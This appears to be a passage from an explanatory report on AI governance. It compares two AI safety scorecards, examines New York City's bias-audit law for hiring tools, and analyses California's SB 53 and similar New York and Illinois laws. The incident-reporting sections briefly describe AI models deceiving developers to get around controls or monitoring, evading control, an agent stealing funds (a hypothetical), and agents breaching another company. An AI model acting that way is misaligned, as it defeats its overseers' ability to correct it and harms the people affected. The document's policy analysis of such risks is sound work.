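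Authority over releases is just as unclear. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind does not make clear who could halt a release against its executives' wishes, Meta gives its board no power over releases, and xAI names no decision-maker.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. The reviewers found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic had committed to pause on its own, but now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. Such changes need not affect a company's transparency score. In 2025, seven of the 13 companies earned the point for disclosing their risk thresholds, and a company that published laxer thresholds the next year would keep the point.

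### A second scorecard

The Future of Life Institute tries to judge the quality of a company's safety practices as well as how much it discloses. The fourth edition of its index, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey of 35 questions, which five companies answered. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0.

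Eight companies appear in the latest editions of both indexes.

| Company | Transparency index (December 2025) | AI Safety Index, overall (July 2026) | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ (2.66) | B+ | D+ |
| Google | 41 | C (2.01) | B- | D |
| OpenAI | 35 | C (2.28) | B- | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F (0.47) | D- | F |
| Meta | 31 | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F |
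| Alibaba | 26 | D- (0.87) | D | F |
| Mistral | 18 | F (0.33) | D- | F |
| xAI | 14 | F (0.65) | D | F |

The two rankings are similar, although the models they cover are about a year apart. Their rank correlation is about 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. DeepSeek is the main exception, ranking fourth on transparency but seventh on safety. It lets anyone download its flagship model and discloses a good deal about how the model works and how it was trained, which earns it points on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. But it has no safety framework, and the safety experts found little else to assess.

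The similarity would probably be weaker if more companies were in both indexes. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs do not appear in the AI Safety Index, which concentrates on the developers of the most capable models. IBM has the highest transparency score ever, yet METR lists it as having summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks. That may be reasonable for a company with less capable models, but it shows that a transparency score depends little on plans for a catastrophe.

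The last two columns of the table support the same conclusion. Anthropic earned a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for "existential safety", meaning its preparations for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

The AI Safety Index is closer to what most readers want to know, but its grades are harder to check. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The indicators also include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company can lose credit for disagreeing with a policy. The Foundation Model Transparency Index's yes-or-no scores leave much less room for such judgements, but it has a possible conflict of interest because the Stanford centre that houses it has partnerships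 with Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues state that the partnerships did not affect the results, and readers can compare the scores with the published reports.

### True, safe or merely disclosed

IBM reported how well its model resisted seven kinds of harmful behaviour, with scores from 0.81 to 0.87 on a scale where higher is better. IBM earned a point for publishing the results and would have earned the same point if every score had been 0.2. The researchers did not rerun the tests to check the figures.

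The Future of Life Institute also says that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. It struggles to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them. Other evidence sometimes helps. For example, the experts considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it.

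Wan and colleagues value transparency as a means to other ends, such as better regulation and better-informed customers, and do not present their scores as a measure of safety. Because companies' disclosures may be false, they reward those that outsiders can check. For example, a company earns the point for a reproducible risk test only if it publishes the code and the prompts (the inputs to the model) so that others can rerun the test. This rule is sensible, but only IBM met it in 2025.

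The total score is still a poor guide to a model's risks because many indicators cover other topics. IBM finished 49 points ahead of Anthropic, but 31 of those points came from indicators on data, computing power and other resources. The ten indicators on risks and safeguards are more informative about risk, and on those IBM earned nine points and Anthropic seven.

The stronger argument for the index is that it gets companies to disclose information. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and for three companies this accounted for about half their points. Some disclosures were trivial, such as clarifications that a company had not paid people to create training data. Others were more useful. An earlier study had found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they kept their promise to the White House to protect their models from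 theft. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the index described their protections against theft, and Wan and colleagues report that some did so because of the index.

The size of this effect is hard to determine. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports scored 54 on average, and those whose reports the researchers compiled scored 25, but the companies that agreed to take part may have been more open to begin with. On six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as its terms of use, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

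Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies approached in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. One company that declined said its staff were too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. Declining can spare a company a low score. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined in 2025 and received no score, while xAI, which also did not submit a report, received 14.

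## Compulsory bias audits in New York City: Local Law 144

In New York City, an employer that uses certain software to choose between job applicants must arrange a yearly audit of the software for bias and publish the results. The City Council passed this law, Local Law 144, in November 2021, and the city began to enforce it in July 2023. According to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers everyday hiring software rather than the frontier models covered by New York State's RAISE Act, but the city has enforced it for more than three years, so there is evidence about how companies respond.

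### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give a candidate a score, classification or recommendation. It covers promotions as well as hiring, and it exempts things like spreadsheets and junk email filters. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined this phrase in a rule of April 2023. A tool is covered only if the employer does one of the following:

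- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

A recruiter who ranks applicants by a tool's score and interviews the top twenty is using a tool the law covers. If another recruiter used the same tool but gave its score slightly less weight than years of experience, the law would not require an audit.

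An employer with a covered tool has three duties:

- **Audit.** An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.
- **Publication.** The employer must post a summary on the jobs section of its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data and the results for each group. The summary must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.
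- **Notice.** Candidates who live in the city must get at least ten business days' notice that the employer will use a tool, and learn which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. A notice on the employer's website or in the job advertisement is enough.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using a tool without a valid audit counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues calculate a maximum of $547,500 a year for this, at $1,500 a day. Failures to give required notices count as separate violations too. Employers do not have to send their audits to the city, and the city keeps no public collection of them.

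### Calculating an impact ratio

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares a group's success rate with that of the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Suppose a tool screens 600 applications and selects some for interview. The numbers below are invented and cover only two racial groups to keep the table short.

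| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 | 145 | 48.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 126 | 42.0% | 0.87 |
| White applicants | 400 | 190 | 47.5% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 200 | 81 | 40.5% | 0.85 |
| White men | 200 | 100 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 90 | 45.0% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 45 | 45.0% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 36 | 36.0% | 0.72 |

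The tool selects 36% of Black women and 50% of white men, so the ratio for Black women is 0.36 ÷ 0.50, or 0.72. The ratios for sex alone and race alone are much closer to 1, so the combined ratios are needed to show the size of this gap.

US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's example audit, for a tool that scores applicants on "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Under Local Law 144, an employer could post that result and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

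For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can be misleading. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, women have a quarter of the men's chance of an interview. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) likewise objects that the required figures do not represent how employers use these tools.

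### What 155 students found

Wright and colleagues studied how many employers had posted an audit or a notice. They started with employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, added the country's top 100 internship providers and some employers they had found in a pilot study, and removed those far from New York. They drew a random sample of 391 from the remaining 511. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the employers' websites and their profiles on job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether they had missed anything.

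They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The 5% rate for audits may be too high for similar employers in general, because the researchers had included employers from the pilot study, some of which they already knew had posted audits. The count of notices may be too low, because the students did not apply for jobs and so could not see notices that employers sent to applicants.

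Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know how many of the roughly 95% of these employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use a hiring tool, may use one but give its score too little weight for the law to apply, or may have an audit and be hiding it. The employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, does not have to tell anyone what it decided, and faces no formal process for challenging the decision. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

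Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Another had posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered.

The audits that employers posted were strikingly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. It did not reply when the researchers asked about it, and may have stopped using the tool. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers hide bad results, but this is the most likely explanation for the pattern. According to the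 unraveling argument, job seekers will treat a missing audit as a bad sign. They have little reason to do so here, because employers that don't use a hiring tool have no audit to post either.

In a longer search, Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months looking for audits, and by November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. Some employers and auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer see whether a tool had improved.

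### The city's own checks

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few, partly because some never reached it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls were misdirected. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. A working helpline would probably still have received few complaints, since an applicant who gets no notice may never learn that a tool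 was used.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the bias auditor's independence, the data and methods, and how the company posted its results. These violations are unproven, but the difference is too large for a few borderline cases to explain. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

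The choice of companies was an even bigger weakness. The department took the 32 from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of companies that had published audits. The review therefore covered employers that had made some effort to comply, and could not have caught one that used a covered tool and posted nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, given how little the department had looked for violations. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and closer review of posted audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to start its own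 investigations, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could do so and rarely did.

### Missing data and the employers' case

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from a table of applicants and results without running the tool, which makes the audit feasible but shallow. Most employers rent their tools, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see the training data or the inner workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave the auditor to work out how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

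Even the basic table is often incomplete. Many employers do not record applicants' race and gender, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. The auditor must state how many people are missing from the calculation but does not have to estimate their effect. In the example above, suppose another 100 people applied without giving their sex, and the tool selected 25 of them. If all 100 were women, the ratio for women would fall from 0.87 to 0.78. That is an extreme assumption, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often put a tool below the four-fifths line. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the audits that Wright and colleagues read, this removed a fifth of the impact ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

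An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool, if the employer contributes its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling helps small employers, which may have too few applicants for a meaningful calculation. But the pooled result may be a poor guide to how the tool performs at the employer that posts it.

Employers reasonably complain that the law's scope is unclear. Whether a score counts for more than any other criterion depends on what recruiters do, which may vary between offices or go unrecorded. DLA Piper, which advises employers, calls the question "highly fact-specific". The city itself needed two rounds of proposed rules and delayed enforcement twice. However, industry is partly to blame, because its lobbying helped to shape the definition of a covered tool, according to research that Gerchick and colleagues cite.

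The legal risk of publishing is a stronger argument. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.7 gives federal regulators and applicants' lawyers evidence against it, and the law has no safe harbor protecting employers from punishment for what they disclose. A first fine for posting nothing is at most $500, while a tutoring company paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal case about software that rejected every older applicant. Such blanket rejection is not typical, but a lawyer might still advise a client that posting nothing is cheaper.

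Wright and colleagues suggest that the law should cover any tool that scores or ranks job seekers, however the employer claims to use it. This would remove most of the uncertainty and make a missing audit much easier to recognise as a violation. The legal risk would remain, and addressing it probably requires either a safe harbor or fines large enough to make nondisclosure expensive.

### What a candidate can do

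A candidate who finds an audit learns how the tool treated groups of past applicants, but not why it gave this candidate a low score or whether the score was fair. None of the audits that Wright and colleagues collected had enough explanation to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. They also did not show how human recruiters would have treated the same applicants, so a candidate worried about a ratio of 0.75 cannot tell whether a person would be fairer.

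The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, but Local Law 144 does not require the employer to provide an alternative process. Other laws may require one, for instance for a disabled applicant. The candidate can also ask what data the tool uses, where it comes from and how long the employer keeps it, and the employer has 30 days to answer.

On its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites complaints about a missing audit, summary or notice, but does not list biased results. To challenge a biased result, a candidate would need to use anti-discrimination law, by suing or by going to a body such as the city's Commission on Human Rights. A posted audit may be most useful then, since a lawyer can make much better use of a low impact ratio than an applicant choosing where to apply.

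### Stronger enforcement in 2026

The main change in 2026 was in the department that enforces the law. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner early in the year, and the mayor has since expanded its budget and staff. A November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), names algorithmic decision-making as an early focus of Levine's and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that the city's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* orders a study of how such tools affect employees and keeps the 2021 definition of a covered tool.

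Law firms have an interest in predicting tough enforcement, and much of Levine's early work has concerned prices and subscriptions. But WilmerHale also notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If the department uses them on employers that have posted nothing, it could find out whether those employers use a covered tool and whether they have an audit they chose not to publish, which the students could not determine.

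## State laws on frontier AI: California's SB 53 and the laws that followed it

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish safety documents and report serious incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed very similar laws. SB 53 identifies the companies it applies to by their computing power and revenue. This leaves less room for judgement than New York City's Local Law 144, under which employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to their hiring tools.

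AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with revenues of $200 million that trains a frontier model therefore has only the lighter duties, while a company with revenues of $2 billion that trains only smaller models has none.

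### Why California chose disclosure

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after his stricter 2024 bill, SB 1047, failed. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, pay for a yearly outside audit and keep the ability to shut the models down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts to suggest a workable alternative. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group.

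Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), was guided by the principle "trust but verify". It did not endorse a particular bill, but Wiener rewrote SB 53 within weeks to follow its recommendations. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, his office said the new version would turn companies' voluntary promises into law, so that companies that kept them would not be at a disadvantage.

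*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report of November 2026 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), gives the fullest account of the reasoning behind SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which detailed rules written now may be ineffective and hard to remove, but waiting for better evidence may expose people to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, and government bodies are supposed to verify what the companies say about those practices.

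SB 53 does not specify how reliably a model must refuse to help with a biological weapon. The developer sets its own threshold, publishes it and must then keep to it. If it promises certain safeguards for any model above the threshold and releases one without them, it breaks the law. The weakness of this approach is that a developer can reduce these obligations by promising less.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

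### What counts as a catastrophe or an incident

Most of SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
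- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

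A developer must report a "critical safety incident", of which there are four types:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury" (the weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs);
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury";
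- a model "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Deception is the only type of incident that developers must report before anyone is harmed, so the law covers few near misses. If thieves copied the weights of a leading model and sold them abroad, the developer would not have to report it until someone was hurt. Nor would a developer have to report that its AI agent stole $300 million from a bank, unless the agent had deceived the developer in the way described above or the theft led to an injury.

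### Who must tell what to whom

The law's main duties do not all apply to the same companies, and much of the information never becomes public. In the table, Cal OES is the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services.

| Duty | Who must comply | Who receives the information | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Anyone, on the company's website | Yes, with redactions |
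| Transparency report at release | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Anyone, on the company's website | Yes, with redactions |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Cal OES | No |
| Incident reports | All frontier developers | Cal OES, or an authority such as the police in an emergency | Only anonymised yearly information |
| No false statements | All frontier developers, with an extra rule for large ones | Whoever the company addresses | If the statement is public |
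| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers, with an extra duty for large ones | The state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people in the company | Only anonymised yearly information |

**The safety framework** must cover ten topics, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, protects unreleased weights from theft, responds to incidents and manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The company must also describe its approach to using outside assessors, though it need not hire any. It must review the framework every year. It can still weaken a pledge, as the AI Safety Index found that several companies had done, but it must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change.

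**The transparency report** is due before or when a company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. Google's three-week delay in publishing the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably break the law today. A model used only by the company's own staff does not require a report because it has not been released.

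**Summaries of risk from internal use** partly fill that gap. A large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates in writing. The state could learn about the risks of a model like Anthropic's Model 2 even if the company never mentioned the model in public. Cal OES must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to see them.

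Developers must report incidents to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to Cal OES need only give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. The law does not require logs or a technical cause. The developer may file an amended report when it learns more.

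Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The office must review reports from developers but does not have to review those from the public. It can share reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the listed recipients do not include other AI companies, which could look for the same flaw in their own systems.

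The California Public Records Act does not apply to these reports, so journalists cannot obtain them by request. Legislators argued that publication could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of a flaw that has not been fixed, but a weaker reason to withhold the report two years later. From January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may struggle to say anything useful without revealing which company it is describing.

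**The ban on false statements** applies to materially false or misleading statements by frontier developers about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, it also covers claims about following their own frameworks. A company has a defence if it spoke in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. The ban may matter because it also applies to interviews and blog posts that no law requires.

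**Penalties** apply only to large frontier developers and go up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for them. A single penalty is at most 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue, but repeated violations could cost more, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity. A smaller frontier developer, such as a start-up with $200 million in revenue, must also report incidents and tell the truth, but this part of the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

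### Protection for whistleblowers

Outsiders see so little that the state may depend on employees to reveal a violation. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, and from using a contract to prevent such reports. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's rules on frontier developers or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.

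If an employee shows that retaliation for whistleblowing probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, and a judge can block the retaliation while the case continues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who makes a report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. A director or officer accused in a report does not receive that report.

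Critics of SB 53's whistleblower protections object mainly to the definition of a covered employee, which includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests whether models will help users with weapons clearly qualifies, but an engineer in another department who happens to see the results probably does not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Wiener's office had said in July 2025 that the bill protected contractors too, but the final definition mentions only employees.

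Supporters can reply that SB 53 leaves California's older whistleblower law in place, and that employees outside the safety team can use it to report violations of SB 53. The gap in protection is therefore widest when one of these employees sees a grave danger that breaks no rule, which is plausible because SB 53 sets few safety standards of its own. SB 53's whistleblower protection also does not cover disclosures to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR.

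### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, about a week after President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). In 2026 the legislature replaced the original text with one much closer to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

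The two laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and the same figures for deaths and damage. New York also copied the rule on redactions. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) allows a company to remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from its published documents, but the company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

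New York gives developers much less time than California to report an incident. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, puts the limit at 72 hours after a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. If a developer notices strange behaviour by a model on 1 March and concludes on 8 March that it was a critical safety incident, the report to New York is due by 11 March. California's 15 days would end on 16 or 23 March, depending on whether the incident counts as discovered on 1 or 8 March. New York's 72 hours could start before 8 March, because the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a statement from the law's sponsors, says that developers must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has happened.

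Large developers must also register with New York State. DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026 and will receive the incident reports. As in California, the public cannot obtain these reports through a records request, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). None of the act's ten sections deals specifically with whistleblowers.

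Illinois went further on verification with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It requires a large developer to have an independent auditor check every year whether it follows its own safety framework, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The audit checks compliance rather than safety, so a developer whose framework allows a dangerous release could make that release and still pass. Even so, someone outside the company looks for broken commitments every year, without waiting for a leak.

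| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, rewritten in 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Who receives incident reports | Cal OES | DIGIT | The state |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | Set by the act |
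| State registration | Not in the act | Large developers | Not a stated focus of the act |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Large developers |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Enforcement similar to the other two |

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. It also reports that OpenAI supports using them as the basis for a national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism".

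### Are the thresholds too high?

The computing threshold is simple, but it measures the resources used to train a model rather than the danger it poses. A Carnegie Endowment report (2025) warns that such limits can miss smaller models that gain worrying abilities through more efficient training. Suppose a model needs 3 × 10^26 operations to become good at cyberattacks. If better methods cut that requirement to a tenth, a later model with the same ability would need only 3 × 10^25 and fall outside the law. A lower threshold could cover that model, but Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition would burden relatively harmless ones.

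California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify which companies meet them. But it can only recommend changes. The Legislature also acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

The threshold for reporting an incident is harder to defend. Regulators can learn with the least harm from events that nearly caused a disaster, but SB 53 leaves most of these out. Excluding minor malfunctions avoids overwhelming a small office with reports, which is the usual defence of a high threshold, but it doesn't justify excluding serious events such as stolen weights and escaped agents. The question became practical in 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face.

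*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after pressure from the technology industry. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee confirms that they removed audits that would have been compulsory from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold to address opponents' concerns. Another change broadened the law by lowering a threshold of more than 100 deaths, described in the committee's earlier analysis, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

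### Cost, and conflict with Washington

Companies object to the cost and to having to follow many different state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics fear the requirements could burden developers and slow innovation. In testimony at the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer argued that, with more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country, one or two large states could in effect impose the strictest rules on every company. He said California and New York should not set policy for the whole nation.

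The argument about cost is weak for SB 53. Its most demanding duties, such as publishing a safety framework and summarising risk assessments, apply only to companies with revenues above $500 million, many of which already published frameworks and system cards. Because the three laws are similar, a company can probably use most of the same documents in all three states. Costs would rise if other states passed similar laws with different definitions. Illinois's yearly audit adds an expense, though presumably a small one compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

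Thierer's point about who should decide is stronger, since these models are sold nationwide and their risks cross state borders. In December 2025 Trump tried to restrain the states by signing an order that threatened to withhold federal funds from those with conflicting AI laws. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* finds that the order helped narrow or reverse legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas but did not stop the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

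Congress may replace the state laws with a similar federal law. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which builds on the three state laws. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws that target the development of AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December.

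Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that all three state laws let developers meet some of their duties by complying with a federal standard that is substantially equivalent or stricter. In California this option covers incident reporting. Cal OES must first approve the federal standard, and a developer that chooses to follow the standard and then breaks it also violates SB 53. A company using this option would avoid reporting the same event under two sets of rules, but it would still have to report.

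### Compliance and enforcement in 2026

The most persistent criticism of SB 53 is that it relies much more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes Newsom saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

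In the law's first year, the public can check whether a company has published a framework and whether it published a report with a new model. But if a company has announced no incidents, outsiders cannot tell whether it had none, had one below the reporting threshold, reported one in confidence or broke the law. They similarly cannot tell whether a New York City employer that posts no audit is breaking the law. Under SB 53, however, Cal OES receives the incident reports, and its first yearly report should show at least whether companies are using the system.

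According to Singer and colleagues, California must now decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort through information about incidents. The level of detail may matter most for enforcement. The Attorney General will find it very hard to prove a violation if a framework promises only "appropriate safeguards". Naming particular tests and scores makes violations easy to recognise, but the tests may be out of date within months. Sorting incident reports is also difficult, because an emergency official may not be able to tell from a few plain sentences whether a model's deception was just odd or a sign of danger.

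They also want more capacity for independent evaluation, fuller information on serious incidents and preparation for AI that automates its own development. Their report is a guide to making the law work rather than a neutral assessment of whether it does. One author, Cuéllar, helped lead the group that proposed the approach and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at Cal OES.

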